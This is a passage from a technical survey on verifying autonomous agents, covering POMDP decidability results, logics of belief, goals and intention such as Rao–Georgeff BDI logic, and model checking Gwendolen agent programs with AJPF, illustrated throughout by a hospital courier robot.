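| "Not there" | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | 0.095/0.140 ≈ 0.68 |

After a "not there" reading, the parcel is still more likely to be on the shelf than not. A second "not there" reading lowers the probability that it is on the shelf to 0.19, provided the sensor's errors are independent. If the sensor misses the parcel because the label is torn, a second reading adds almost no information.

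The belief state contains everything in the robot's history that helps predict what comes next. One can therefore turn a POMDP into a belief MDP, which is an MDP whose states are belief states. However, there are infinitely many belief states, so a checker cannot list them all, unlike the courier's four states.

### Why no algorithm can check a threshold

A checker can decide in polynomial time whether some policy for an MDP reaches a target with probability above 0.5, but no algorithm can decide this for POMDPs. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states that the best probability cannot be approximated either, since no algorithm can even tell whether it is above 2/3 or below 1/3.

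The proof turns a computer program into a POMDP. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) gives a version that uses two-counter machines, like the proof for PCTL. This version needs only one possible observation, so the agent learns nothing as it acts, and its policy amounts to a fixed list of actions or a random choice among such lists. The POMDP treats the list as a claimed record of the machine's computation from start to halt, and moves to the target if the record passes a check.

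Checking the order of the instructions is easy, but checking the counters is not. Suppose the list writes a counter's value as a run of *n* identical actions and later copies it as a run of *m*. The POMDP has only finitely many states, so it cannot count to arbitrary numbers to test whether *n* = *m*. A classic solution is to toss coins and collect two kinds of vote:

- *Different*: pick one of the two runs at random and toss 20 coins for each action in it. If all land heads, this is a vote for "different".
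- *Equal*: toss 10 coins for each action in both runs. If all land heads, this is a vote for "equal".

If *n* = *m*, both votes have the same probability, 2⁻²⁰ⁿ. If the runs differ by even one action, a vote for "different" is at least 512 times as likely as a vote for "equal". Votes are extremely rare, so the list has to repeat the whole record until there are, say, ten votes. The POMDP rejects the record only if all ten are for "different". A correct record then passes with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999, and a false one with probability at most 0.02. Because the tosses run through the entire record, the POMDP can catch a single wrong value anywhere in it.

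If the machine halts, a correct record exists, and repeating it often enough reaches the target with probability close to 0.999. If the machine never halts, every record that ends in a halt is false, and no policy reaches the target with probability above 0.02. An algorithm that could compare the best probability with 0.5 would therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the closely related problem of whether a probabilistic automaton accepts any word with probability above a given threshold.

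### What algorithms can still decide

The proof relies on exact probabilities and unlimited time. Giving up either makes some questions decidable.

If the agent must reach the target with probability 1, only the set of states it might be in matters, not how likely each one is. The answer is therefore the same whether the parcel sensor is right 90 per cent of the time or 70. A POMDP with *n* states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 sets of possible states, so a checker can work through them, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

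Whether the probability of success can be made *arbitrarily close* to 1 is a different question, and it is undecidable in general. Suppose the robot may open only one of two lockers and uses a noisy sensor to find the right one. It can raise its chance of success above 0.99 or 0.9999 by taking more readings, but no policy reaches 1.

LTL objectives are harder still, because it is undecidable whether a policy can satisfy one even with probability 1. The proofs, however, rely on policies with infinite memory, which robots don't have. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) shows that the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete when policies are limited to finite memory. The paper uses parity objectives, into which any LTL formula can be translated. These give each state a number, called a priority, and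 require the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even. If any finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 1, then so does one with at most 2^(3*dn*) memory states, where *d* is the number of priorities and *n* the number of states in the model. For four states and two priorities, this bound is about 16.8 million. For probability thresholds below 1, the problem remains undecidable even with finite memory.

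**POMDPs that reveal their state.** Remembering only the set of possible states is not always enough. For example, suppose a robot without sensors is in a corridor beside a staircase, and at each step it has some chance of falling down the stairs and staying there. It will eventually fall, but the set of possible states remains {corridor, stairs} forever, just as it would if the robot had a real chance of never falling.

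Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, rule out this build-up of uncertainty. A POMDP is *weakly revealing* if, under every policy, the agent can work out its exact state infinitely often with probability 1. It is *strongly revealing* if every visit to a state has some chance of revealing that state. For strongly revealing POMDPs, the sets of possible states are enough to decide all parity objectives with probability 1, while the weak version is enough only for some of them. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, then showed that one can also approximate the best probability in the strong class:

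| Question | All POMDPs | Strongly revealing POMDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | In EXPTIME |
| Meet a parity objective with probability 1 | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Meet it with probability arbitrarily close to 1 | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Approximate the best probability of meeting it | Undecidable | In EXPTIME |

The parcel sensor never reveals the state, however often the robot looks. Scales under the shelf would reveal it even if they worked only one time in twenty, as long as they were never wrong when they worked. Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelations are common in practice, for example in systems that occasionally reset in a way the agent can observe, but they leave this to future work. *REBA* (2026) applies the idea to robot planning, using moments when the state becomes clear as fixed points for its plan.

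Fijalkow and colleagues found another class of POMDPs that covers the parcel example without any scales. A POMDP is *posterior-deterministic* if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once an agent knows the state, it therefore knows every later state too. The parcel example meets this condition as long as nobody moves the parcel while the robot looks. For any POMDP in this class, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target to any desired precision. The class also includes the case where a hospital has a few candidate sets of odds and a probability for each, because the true set is a hidden state that never changes.

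Fijalkow and colleagues also cite a result that one can approximate the highest probability of satisfying a safety objective in every POMDP. A requirement such as "never crash" is therefore easier to analyse than one such as "eventually reach the ward".

**Bounded horizons.** With a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so one could in principle try them all. But the number of histories grows quickly. With three actions and two observations, ten steps allow 6¹⁰, about 60 million. Finding the best expected reward is PSPACE-complete. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) prove that it remains PSPACE-hard for revealing POMDPs, so revelations, which help with unlimited time, do not lower the complexity here. If the agent either sees the exact state or nothing at all, the problem is only NP-complete.

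**Small policies.** A designer can also fix the policy's memory in advance, perhaps to four memory states, and search for the best policy of that size. PAYNT, one of the tools that Andriushchenko and colleagues compared, constructs such policies directly. A small policy is easy to run on a robot, but a larger one might do much better. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) point out in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* that no algorithm can compute how much memory is needed. PRISM and Storm instead compute correct upper and lower bounds on the best probability, though these bounds may never converge.

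Zhou and colleagues combine several of these ideas for full LTL. Their planner first finds sets of states from which a single policy succeeds with probability 1, whichever of the states the robot is in. Having a separate policy for each state would not be enough. For example, a robot that might be on either of two floors, and has to turn left on one and right on the other, would not know which policy to follow. The planner then simulates possible futures and looks for actions that concentrate the belief state on these sets. The probability it reports is a guaranteed lower bound, so a low figure may mean only that the planner has not found a good policy yet. In their experiments, the planner found reliable policies in cases where existing planners failed.

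### Formulas about the belief state

In all these problems, the formula describes the hidden state, such as whether the robot is in the ward. A designer may also want to say what the robot has to find out before it acts. Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Distribution Temporal Logic*, introduced a logic with two kinds of atomic statement. One says that the hidden state belongs to a given set, and the other compares some function of the belief state with a number. For example,

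¬moving U (b(obstacle) < 0.05)

means that the robot stays put until the probability of an obstacle is below 0.05, and that this eventually happens. PCTL cannot express this directly. A PCTL threshold concerns the probability of future traces, whereas b(obstacle) is what the robot's readings so far imply about the present. The robot can satisfy the formula and still hit an obstacle, because a probability below 0.05 is not zero.

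The logic can also refer to entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two possibilities, entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when it considers both equally likely. For the parcel, it starts at about 0.29. A "there" reading lowers it to 0.05, but a "not there" reading raises it to 0.91. A robot told to look until entropy is below 0.1 would therefore have to look again after a "not there" reading.

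Jones and colleagues tested the logic on a simulated rescue robot that searches two rooms for survivors and carries them to safety. The sensor detects a survivor with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1, and an attempt to pick someone up fails with probability 0.4. One policy changed rooms on a fixed schedule, while the other changed rooms once the entropy of its estimates for the current room was low enough. In 250 runs of 16 steps each, all survivors were safe at the end in 86 per cent of runs with the schedule and 91.6 per cent with the entropy rule. The difference of 14 runs is about two standard errors, which is modest evidence for the entropy rule. The researchers used the logic only to score the runs; they wrote both policies by hand and left synthesis for later.

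Later work does construct policies. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* describes *Gaussian distribution temporal logic*, which suits robots that represent their position as a bell curve. Xuan and Wang (2025), in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives*, handle general POMDPs but allow only linear inequalities on the belief state, such as b(obstacle) < 0.05, which excludes conditions on entropy. A finite trace must also be able to satisfy the formula. They combine the belief MDP with an automaton for the formula, much as an LTL checker does, and use simulation to search the belief states reachable from the start. In their example, a drone must locate a target on a grid using a sensor that reports only the target's rough direction. It succeeds once the probability that the target is in some square is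 high enough. The search converges to the best policy as the number of simulations grows, but it gives no guarantee after any fixed number.

A formula about the belief state is only as reliable as the sensor model behind it. If the parcel sensor is actually right 70 per cent of the time, a "there" reading should raise the probability to 0.978, but the robot's model gives 0.994. A robot that may act only above 0.99 would then act when it should look again, and a monitor using the same sensor model would report no violation.

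## Beliefs, goals and intentions as logical operators

Suppose two courier robots both take the long route and reach the ward. One does so because it believes the short route is blocked. The other has a fault that makes it turn left at every junction, and the long route happens to go left. Their traces are identical, so no formula about single traces can distinguish them, although the second robot will get lost when the hospital sends it elsewhere. Two of the hospital's requirements depend on this difference. The robot may take the short route only if it believes the corridor is clear, and it must keep the goal of delivering the medicine until it has done so or believes delivery is impossible. To express these requirements, a logic needs operators for what an agent believes, wants and intends.

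### Bratman's theory of intention

Most logics of this kind start from the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman argued that beliefs and desires alone cannot explain how people act, because nobody has time to work out the best action at every moment. People therefore form intentions, which are commitments to partial plans. An intention controls what someone does, while a desire may only influence it. People tend not to reconsider their intentions, and they make further plans to carry them out and rule out conflicting options. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give the example of someone who intends to visit Paris in spring and later settles on a weekend, a train and a hotel. That person gives up the intention only after making the trip, coming to believe it is impossible, or abandoning a larger intention that the trip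 was meant to serve. Computer scientists call this the belief–desire–intention (BDI) account of agency.

### Worlds that an agent considers possible

In the usual semantics for belief, B φ ("the agent believes φ") is true if φ is true in every world the agent considers possible. If the courier cannot see the corridor from the pharmacy, it considers two worlds possible, one with a clear corridor and one with a blocked corridor. B clear and B blocked are then both false. The requirement G (short → B clear), where "short" means that the robot takes the short route, keeps it off that route until it has seen that the corridor is clear.

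Three conditions on the possible worlds give belief its standard logic, known as KD45:

| Condition | Resulting principle |
|---|---|
| The agent always considers at least one world possible | B φ → ¬B ¬φ |
| Any world possible from a possible world is itself possible | B φ → B B φ |
| Any two possible worlds are possible from each other | ¬B φ → B ¬B φ |

The first principle makes the agent's beliefs consistent. The other two make the agent believe that it has the beliefs it has and that it lacks the ones it lacks.

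These worlds have no probabilities attached. After the parcel sensor reads "there", the probability that the parcel is on the shelf is 0.994, but B shelf is still false if the robot treats every world with a non-zero probability as possible. An engineer who wants the robot to act on such readings has to decide which improbable worlds to ignore.

Preference works in the same way. Pref φ is true if φ is true in all the worlds that the agent prefers.

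### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define intention using belief, preference, time and action, although Bratman had argued that it cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Each of their worlds is a single timeline, so LTL formulas can describe it. Agents choose their preferred worlds from those they consider possible. In the slightly simplified form that Meyer and colleagues give, the definitions build on one another. An *achievement goal* is something that the agent prefers to be true eventually and believes to be false now:

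AGoal φ = Pref F φ ∧ B ¬φ

A *persistent goal* is an achievement goal that the agent keeps until it believes that it has succeeded or never will:

PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (B φ ∨ B G ¬φ))

An *intention* is a persistent goal that the agent believes it will achieve by an action of its own:

Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ B F (the agent does something after which φ is true)

For the courier, φ is "delivered". In the pharmacy, the robot believes that the parcel is undelivered and prefers that it be delivered, so it has an achievement goal. If the goal is persistent, the robot keeps it until it believes that the parcel has arrived or never will, whether or not that belief is true. If the parcel falls off in a corridor and the robot takes its empty tray to mean that a nurse has collected the medicine, it drops the goal and still satisfies the definition. If the tray sensor sticks, the robot keeps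 the goal even after delivering the parcel. The hospital therefore also needs a requirement on the accuracy of the robot's beliefs, such as G (B delivered → delivered).

Under the simplified definition, an achievement goal includes B ¬φ, so the robot must go straight from believing that the parcel is undelivered to believing that it has arrived. A robot that is unsure for even one second whether the nurse has taken the parcel violates the definition. Herzig and Longin's version, Pref F B φ ∧ ¬B φ, allows this doubt because the agent only has to lack the belief that it has succeeded. It also makes the goal one of *coming to believe* φ. They argue that an agent can finish with a goal only once it believes the goal achieved, so a general who will never learn whether a message arrived should not have its arrival as a goal of this kind.

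Cohen and Levesque's original definition also lets an agent drop a goal for some other stated reason. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who plans to climb a wall because the dormitory is locked, and no longer needs to when someone opens the door. Leaving the reason open makes the definition more realistic but makes it hard to prove anything general about when agents drop goals.

In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) try to repair three faults that Singh found in the original theory. The most serious is that an agent can succeed without doing anything. If it has a persistent goal and is always right when it believes the goal achieved, the goal must come about, however improbable, unless the agent first comes to believe it impossible. Creel and colleagues keep the assumption that no goal persists for ever and add one that forbids endless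 procrastination, so a committed agent must at some point have a plan and believe it is carrying it out.

Singh's other objections concern intentions to act. Cohen and Levesque define these as persistent goals of having just performed the action. A robot that has just pressed a lift button believes it has done so, so it cannot intend to press it again. Attaching an expected outcome to each action fixes this, as when a lumberjack intends each stroke to make a deeper cut. The original definition also requires an agent to know every step in advance, so a courier with two deliveries cannot intend both until it knows how to interleave them. Creel and colleagues distinguish a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one, which the agent believes it is carrying out now.

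### Intention as an attitude of its own

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, follow Bratman more closely. They add separate operators for belief, goal and intention to a version of CTL\*, in which each world is a tree with one past and many futures. The branches of a tree represent the agent's choices, and different trees represent what it does not know. The courier that cannot see the corridor considers two trees possible, each with a branch for every route. The branch for the short route leads to the ward in one tree and to a blockage in the other.

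An agent has a goal if it is true in all its goal trees, and an intention if it is true in all its intention trees. Rao and Georgeff relate these to beliefs by pruning. For every tree that the agent considers possible, some goal tree contains all or part of it, and for every goal tree, some intention tree contains all or part of that. The courier's goal trees might leave out the branches on which it stays in the pharmacy all day, and its intention trees might keep only the long route. Since pruning never adds a branch, two principles follow:

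Goal EF ward → B EF ward

Intend EF ward → Goal EF ward

The robot can therefore intend to make the ward reachable only if it has this as a goal and believes it is possible. Under two further axioms, an agent attempts any single action it intends to do now, and it eventually drops every intention. Meyer and colleagues find the first axiom rather strict, since an agent might sensibly postpone an action.

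The logic distinguishes attempting an action from succeeding at it. A thief who tries and fails to rob a bank still changes the world, as does a courier that jams a door while trying to open it.

### When to give up

Rao and Georgeff distinguish kinds of agent by when they drop an intention. The formulas use the "weak until" operator W, where φ W ψ is true if φ U ψ is true or φ stays true forever.

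| Commitment | When the agent may drop the intention | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes that it has succeeded | Intend AF φ → A (Intend AF φ W B φ) |
| Single-minded | As above, or it no longer believes success possible | Intend AF φ → A (Intend AF φ W (B φ ∨ ¬B EF φ)) |
| Open-minded | It believes that it has succeeded, or success is no longer among its goals | Intend AF φ → A (Intend AF φ W (B φ ∨ ¬Goal EF φ)) |

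A single-minded courier can give up if both routes close for the day, but only an open-minded one can give up if a nurse cancels the order while the routes are open. Hospitals often cancel orders, so they probably want an open-minded courier. Rao and Georgeff also suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means, so that it does not keep reconsidering its route.

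By the two principles above, an agent that intends AF ward also intends EF ward, and must therefore believe EF ward. A blindly committed robot must keep this belief as long as it keeps its intention. The blind commitment axiom therefore excludes any robot that finds out that the only door to the ward is locked, rather than describing one that goes on pushing against a door it knows is locked.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent always comes to believe that it has succeeded. Under the axiom, the agent keeps its intention until it believes this, and no intention lasts for ever. If its beliefs are also true, it does succeed. They admit that this result is less useful than it sounds, because the proof does not depend on the agent acting on its intentions. Singh's first objection to Cohen and Levesque was the same. Rao and Georgeff also prove that a single-minded agent comes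 to believe that it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs about where those actions lead. Keeping those beliefs is reasonable only in what they call a world free of surprises, which rules out settings such as a hospital.

### Beliefs, goals and foreseen side effects

The two theories connect belief and goals in nearly opposite ways. For Cohen and Levesque, anything true in all the worlds an agent considers possible is also true in the worlds it prefers, so B φ → Pref φ. For Rao and Georgeff, an agent that has an option as a goal must believe that the option exists. Meyer and colleagues attribute the difference to how the theories treat time. On a single timeline, one cannot say that something is possible without saying that it happens, so an agent can only choose among the histories it thinks might be real.

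The principle B φ → Pref φ has awkward results for actions, though it sounds harmless when φ is "the sun will rise". Suppose the courier believes throughout its trip that driving to the ward will run its battery low, and its gauge always shows correctly whether the battery is low. In the pharmacy, B F low is true, so Pref F low is true. Since the courier also believes that the battery is not low now, it has low battery as an achievement goal. It keeps this goal until the gauge shows "low", so the goal is persistent. Because the courier also believes that its own driving will bring the result about, it intends to run its battery low under the simplified definitions.

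In the standard example, someone who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt does not thereby intend to be in pain. Cohen and Levesque wanted their theory to give this result, and it does if the patient at some point stops believing that the filling will hurt, because the goal of being in pain need not persist. Rao and Georgeff object that if the patient never stops believing it, the theory wrongly implies that the patient intends to be in pain.

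In their own logic, every tree the patient considers possible needs a matching goal tree, but there may also be goal trees that match none of these. The patient may therefore have a goal tree in which the tooth is filled painlessly, even though the patient considers no such tree possible. Pain is then not a goal, because it is not true in all the goal trees. The patient can still use the belief about pain in planning, for example by taking a painkiller along.

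Another repair, by Su and others, defines the semantics of preference without a set of preferred worlds. This blocks unwanted side effects, but it also means that an agent can prefer "φ and ψ" without preferring φ, which is strange for most uses of the word "prefer".

Rao and Georgeff's answer fits ordinary usage better, but it makes intention a poor basis for a safety requirement. A formula that forbids the courier robot to *intend* to wake patients still permits a route past their beds at night, even if the robot believes the route will wake them. To forbid such a route, the formula has to mention the waking itself or the robot's belief that it will happen.

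### Giving up because success seems certain

In 1982 Drew McDermott described an agent that gives up an intention too early. Little Nell is tied to a railway track, and Dudley intends to rescue her. He is confident in his plan, so he believes she will be rescued. He sees no point in intending what will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train hits her.

Thomason (2016) explains in *The Little Nell Problem* why both steps of Dudley's reasoning have some merit. To plan a theatre visit, someone who intends to spend August in London has to believe that they will be there. Someone who intends to buy beer can reasonably drop the intention when a friend promises to bring some. The difficulty is allowing the beer buyer to drop the intention without also allowing Dudley to drop his.

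In Cohen and Levesque's logic, agents drop a persistent goal only when they believe it already achieved or impossible, so an agent that intends to save Nell does not stop merely because it expects her to be saved. But the beer buyer must also go to the shop, despite the friend's promise. Thomason calls such agents overly resolute, though he allows that persistence may suit robots that get their goals as commands. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, believing that some branch leads to Nell's safety is no reason to stop, because she may die on the others. But a single-minded agent must still buy the beer, since the promise does not make it believe either that the beer has arrived or that it never will. An open-minded agent could drop the goal, but the axioms do not specify when it should.

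Thomason proposes that an agent should drop an intention if it believes that the goal would come about even if it acted on no plan to achieve it. The rule excludes every plan because excluding one at a time would rule out each of them. Without the long route, the courier could still deliver by the short one, so it would have no reason to intend the long route, and the same argument would rule out the short route. To apply Thomason's rule, one removes every action the courier would take to achieve the delivery and checks whether AF delivered is still true. It may be true if, for example, a nurse is already taking the medicine to the ward.

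The rule gives no clear answer when two agents rely on each other. Suppose two courier robots each promise to deliver the morphine if the other doesn't. Each may conclude that the other will deliver it, and then neither sets out. If each then predicts that the other will reason this way, both set out. Thomason does not count this against the rule, because common sense gives no answer either. A hospital still needs the morphine to arrive, so it would have to assign the delivery to one of the robots.

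### Agents that believe every consequence

If φ is true in every world an agent considers possible, so is everything that follows from φ. Both theories therefore describe agents that believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs, a difficulty known as logical omniscience. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, agents even intend every logically valid formula. A courier robot that believed a complete map of the hospital would already believe which tour of forty wards is shortest, even if its program had never computed that tour. The robot could therefore violate a requirement to take the tour it believes to be shortest because its program had not found it.

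Logical omniscience also conflicts with treating belief as high probability. Suppose the courier robot believes whatever is at least 99 per cent likely, and each of 100 parcels has a 0.994 probability of being in place. The robot then believes that each parcel is in place, so the logic requires it to believe that all 100 are. But if the parcels are independent, the probability that all of them are in place is only about 0.55.

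Rao and Georgeff suggest weakening the semantics so that an agent need not believe what follows from its beliefs. This fits real programs better, but the designer then has to state separately which inferences a robot makes. For example, if a robot believes "the lift is broken" and "if the lift is broken, use the stairs", the designer can no longer infer that it also believes "use the stairs".

### What was still missing after thirty years

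*BDI logics for BDI architectures* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2017) identifies three fundamental problems. First, practical agent systems and formal logics developed separately, and neither helped the other. Second, few of the logics deal with intention revision or contradictory desires, and researchers do not agree on a logic of intention. Third, few publications study how intention interacts with planning, action and belief revision. Herzig and colleagues recommend closer ties to the fields that study these topics.

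An earlier logic, KARO, treats a change of mind as an action. Its *commit* action puts a plan on the agent's agenda, and its *uncommit* action removes it. In the account by Meyer and colleagues, an agent can commit to a plan only if it knows that it can carry the plan out and that the result is one of its goals. It cannot uncommit while it still knows both of these things. A programmer can implement this rule as a check on the agent's present state, whereas the other definitions of persistence refer to a possibly infinite future.

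Dunin-Kęplicz and Szałas (2023), in *Modeling and shadowing paraconsistent BDI agents*, respond directly to Herzig and colleagues, who had also partly blamed the logics' high complexity for the gap between theory and practice. They store beliefs, desires and intentions in databases and give each statement one of four truth values. If a floor sensor reports that the corridor is clear and a camera reports that it is not, "clear" is *inconsistent*. If neither reports anything, it is *unknown*. The contradictory readings affect only statements about the corridor. In classical logic, a robot with these two readings would believe every formula, because everything follows from a contradiction.

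A designer also decides which truth values are good enough to act on. For a rescue robot, Dunin-Kęplicz and Szałas would accept a plan whose effect on the victim is unknown, because trying it is better than doing nothing. When a role changes temporarily, one database can *shadow* another. At night, the courier would follow its night rules on any matter they cover and its day rules on everything else.

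In Dunin-Kęplicz and Szałas's language, queries and shadowing are tractable in the size of the databases, a large improvement on earlier BDI logics, but there are no temporal operators. The designer supplies the functions that turn goals into desires and desires into intentions, and the rules for keeping an intention are in the agent's code rather than in the logic. A query can therefore efficiently determine what the courier intends now, but it cannot establish that the courier will keep the intention until it believes the parcel has been delivered.

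### Deciding BDI logics

Rao and Georgeff's full language can quantify over objects, as in "the robot intends to deliver every parcel". Satisfiability is undecidable even for ordinary first-order logic, so the positive results concern propositional versions, which lack such quantifiers. Herzig and Longin found a simpler propositional logic for Cohen and Levesque's theory, with a complete set of axioms, but according to Creel and colleagues, this logic defines intention without mentioning actions.

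In 2000 Schild showed that the propositional core of Rao and Georgeff's logic can be translated into the μ-calculus, a standard logic for concurrent programs. Its formulas can refer to several kinds of edge between states and define a property by repeatedly marking states, much as a CTL checker computes EF ward. The translation treats each world at each moment as one state, and time, belief, goal and intention as different kinds of edge. B φ then means that every belief edge leads to a state where φ is true. The result also gave Rao and Georgeff's full theory its first axiomatisation.

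Satisfiability for the μ-calculus is EXPTIME-complete, the same as for CTL, although the μ-calculus is more expressive than the BDI logic. Satisfiability for the full BDI logic is harder because the logic contains CTL\*, whose satisfiability problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. Translating the BDI logic into the μ-calculus must therefore make some formulas much longer. The commitment axioms avoid this growth because each of their temporal operators comes directly after an A or an E, as in CTL.

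Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, extends CTL with belief, preference and intention and presents a complete set of axioms, a decidability proof and a model-checking algorithm. As printed, however, the axioms do not allow any agent to intend anything. Three of them are enough to show this:

1. If an agent intends φ, it believes that φ is false now and that φ is possible in the future.
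2. If an agent intends φ and believes that φ and ψ are equivalent, it intends ψ.
3. An agent's beliefs are consistent.

Suppose the courier intends "delivered". By the first axiom, it believes that "delivered" is false now. It also believes that a contradiction, such as "clear and not clear", is false now, so it believes that the two are equivalent. By the second axiom, it then intends the contradiction. By the first axiom again, it must believe that the contradiction could come true, which its consistent beliefs rule out. The paper's example model fits this result, since the agent in it has no intentions. Requiring the agent to believe that φ and ψ are equivalent at all future times, not only now, would block the argument.

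One of the temporal axioms is also wrong. It lets one infer EG φ from conditions on the present and the next step alone, but φ might be true now and false from the next step on. CTL's usual rule requires those conditions to hold everywhere. Cao's soundness claim is therefore wrong for the axioms as printed. Schild's decidability result is unaffected because it does not depend on those axioms.

Model checking is much easier than satisfiability for these logics. A CTL checker needs one extra step, which marks a state with B φ if all its belief edges lead to states marked φ. For the courier, combining four locations with three possible attitudes to the corridor (clear, blocked or unsure) gives at most 12 states. Getting the belief edges right is harder. If an engineer draws them by hand, the checker proves something about the beliefs the engineer assigned to the robot. Proving something about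 the robot itself requires deriving the edges from the data its program stores and updates.

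## Checking the beliefs and goals of an agent program

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for agent programs, runs the robot's own program and checks what it has stored, instead of using possible worlds. "The agent believes *f*" means that *f* follows from its stored beliefs, and "the agent has the goal *f*" means that *f* is in its list of goals.

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) describe a model of a vehicle convoy that would combine clocks, belief edges and intention edges. They decided against using it partly because certification calls for evidence about the program that runs in the vehicle, not about a model derived from it.

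### Beliefs and goals as stored data

Gwendolen is a BDI programming language designed for use with AJPF. A program contains beliefs, rules for deriving further beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard that must be true before the agent may use the plan, and a body of steps. The courier might have these two:

| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| New goal "delivered" | B clear | Take the short route |
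| New goal "delivered" | not B clear | Take the long route |

The guard "not B clear" is true whenever the program cannot derive "clear", so a robot that has not looked at the corridor takes the long route. The agent keeps trying its plans until it believes "delivered", which is blind commitment unless some plan drops the goal.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define the basic formulas of AJPF's property language. (AJPF itself uses single letters, including G for goals.)

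| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B *f* | *f* follows from the agent's beliefs, by the programming language's own rules |
| Goal *f* | *f* is in the agent's goal list |
| Intend *f* | *f* is in the goal list and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| Does *f* | the last action that changed the environment was the agent's action *f* |
| Percept *f* | *f* is true in the environment, which may be a simulation |

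"Not", "or" and the LTL operators other than X combine these formulas. Since *f* must be a single fact, such as "delivered", an agent cannot have beliefs about its own beliefs or about the future. The hospital's requirement on goals therefore needs a programmer to supply a belief called "impossible" and rules for adding it:

G (Goal delivered → (Goal delivered W (B delivered ∨ B impossible)))

The requirement on the short route also needs care, because "Does short" stays true until the next action. G (Does short → B clear) would therefore fail if the robot met a blockage halfway along the corridor and stopped believing "clear". For a single delivery, ¬Does short W B clear avoids this, because it only forbids the robot to set out before it has believed the corridor clear.

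Reading beliefs and goals from the program's lists avoids two problems with possible-worlds semantics. A courier with a complete map believes that a tour of forty wards is the shortest only if its program can derive this, and running down the battery is a goal only if the program has put it in the list of goals. But the logic no longer guarantees that beliefs are consistent. A program can store both "clear" and "blocked", so an engineer has to check G ¬(B clear ∧ B blocked) separately.

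### Running the program on every input

AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a version of the Java virtual machine that can save a program's state at a choice, try one option, then go back and try the others. Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, so AJPF can run any Gwendolen agent this way. It builds the product of the program and a Büchi automaton as it explores. It also recognises states it has already visited, which keeps the search smaller, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains.

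The engineer replaces the real sensors with a test environment that picks inputs at random. The checker explores every possible outcome of each random pick as a separate branch. If the courier has three yes-or-no inputs, there are eight possible combinations after each action and 512 possible sequences after three actions, although many of these may lead to the same state.

Some combinations make little physical sense. In a study of cruise control, Dennis and colleagues included the case where the driver brakes and accelerates at once, which a faulty sensor might well report. A proof that covers all combinations also covers the ones that occur, but a counterexample may describe something that never happens.

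The check covers every combination of the inputs that the engineer has listed, but no other inputs. Dennis and colleagues compiled their lists by hand from the code that turns sensor data into beliefs, and often restricted them to keep the search manageable. They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so they let inputs change only when the agent acts.

### From what happens to what the agent believes

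An ordinary safety property has the form G ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". Dennis and colleagues replace it with G B ¬bad, which they paraphrase as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Strictly, the paraphrase corresponds to G ¬B bad, a weaker formula that is also true of an agent with no belief either way. AJPF's grammar allows G ¬B bad, but it allows G B ¬bad only if "not bad" has a name of its own. Liveness properties change in the same way, from F good to F B good.

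Dennis and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, the agent in many autonomous systems replaces a pilot or operator, and people want to know whether it would make the same decisions as a human given the same information. Second, no model of the real world is complete. A model of the hospital might assume that doors open when pushed, and someone who reads only the final result may never learn of this assumption. Dennis and colleagues therefore leave the world out of the model and write their assumptions into the theorem.

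Their first example is a robot that searches a three-by-three grid of rubble for a survivor. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes of each of the nine squares that it has been there. This says nothing yet about where the robot goes. Three assumptions provide the connection:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square.
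- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is.
- The human stays in one square.

An automatic theorem prover used these assumptions and the AJPF result to prove that the robot eventually finds the human. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the human could keep moving to squares that the robot has just left.

A second robot lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that it eventually believes the human is free, since its sensors might never report that the rubble is clear. They did prove that once it believes a human is at some position, it eventually either intends to free the human or believes the human is free. The two robots need to communicate, so the theorem about the team assumes that every message arrives. AJPF can then check each robot alone, which takes far less computation than checking them together.

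### What checking found in a satellite program

The satellite study used a program that its developers had not written with verification in mind. Each satellite had to take its place in a formation in low Earth orbit and switch to a spare fuel line if one broke. The random inputs allow runs in which a satellite never receives a route, so the formulas include the assumption that requests for a route succeed, much as a fairness assumption excludes endless delay. Some also include the assumption that a satellite will believe it is in position after following a route.

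| What the agent eventually believes | Possible faults | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
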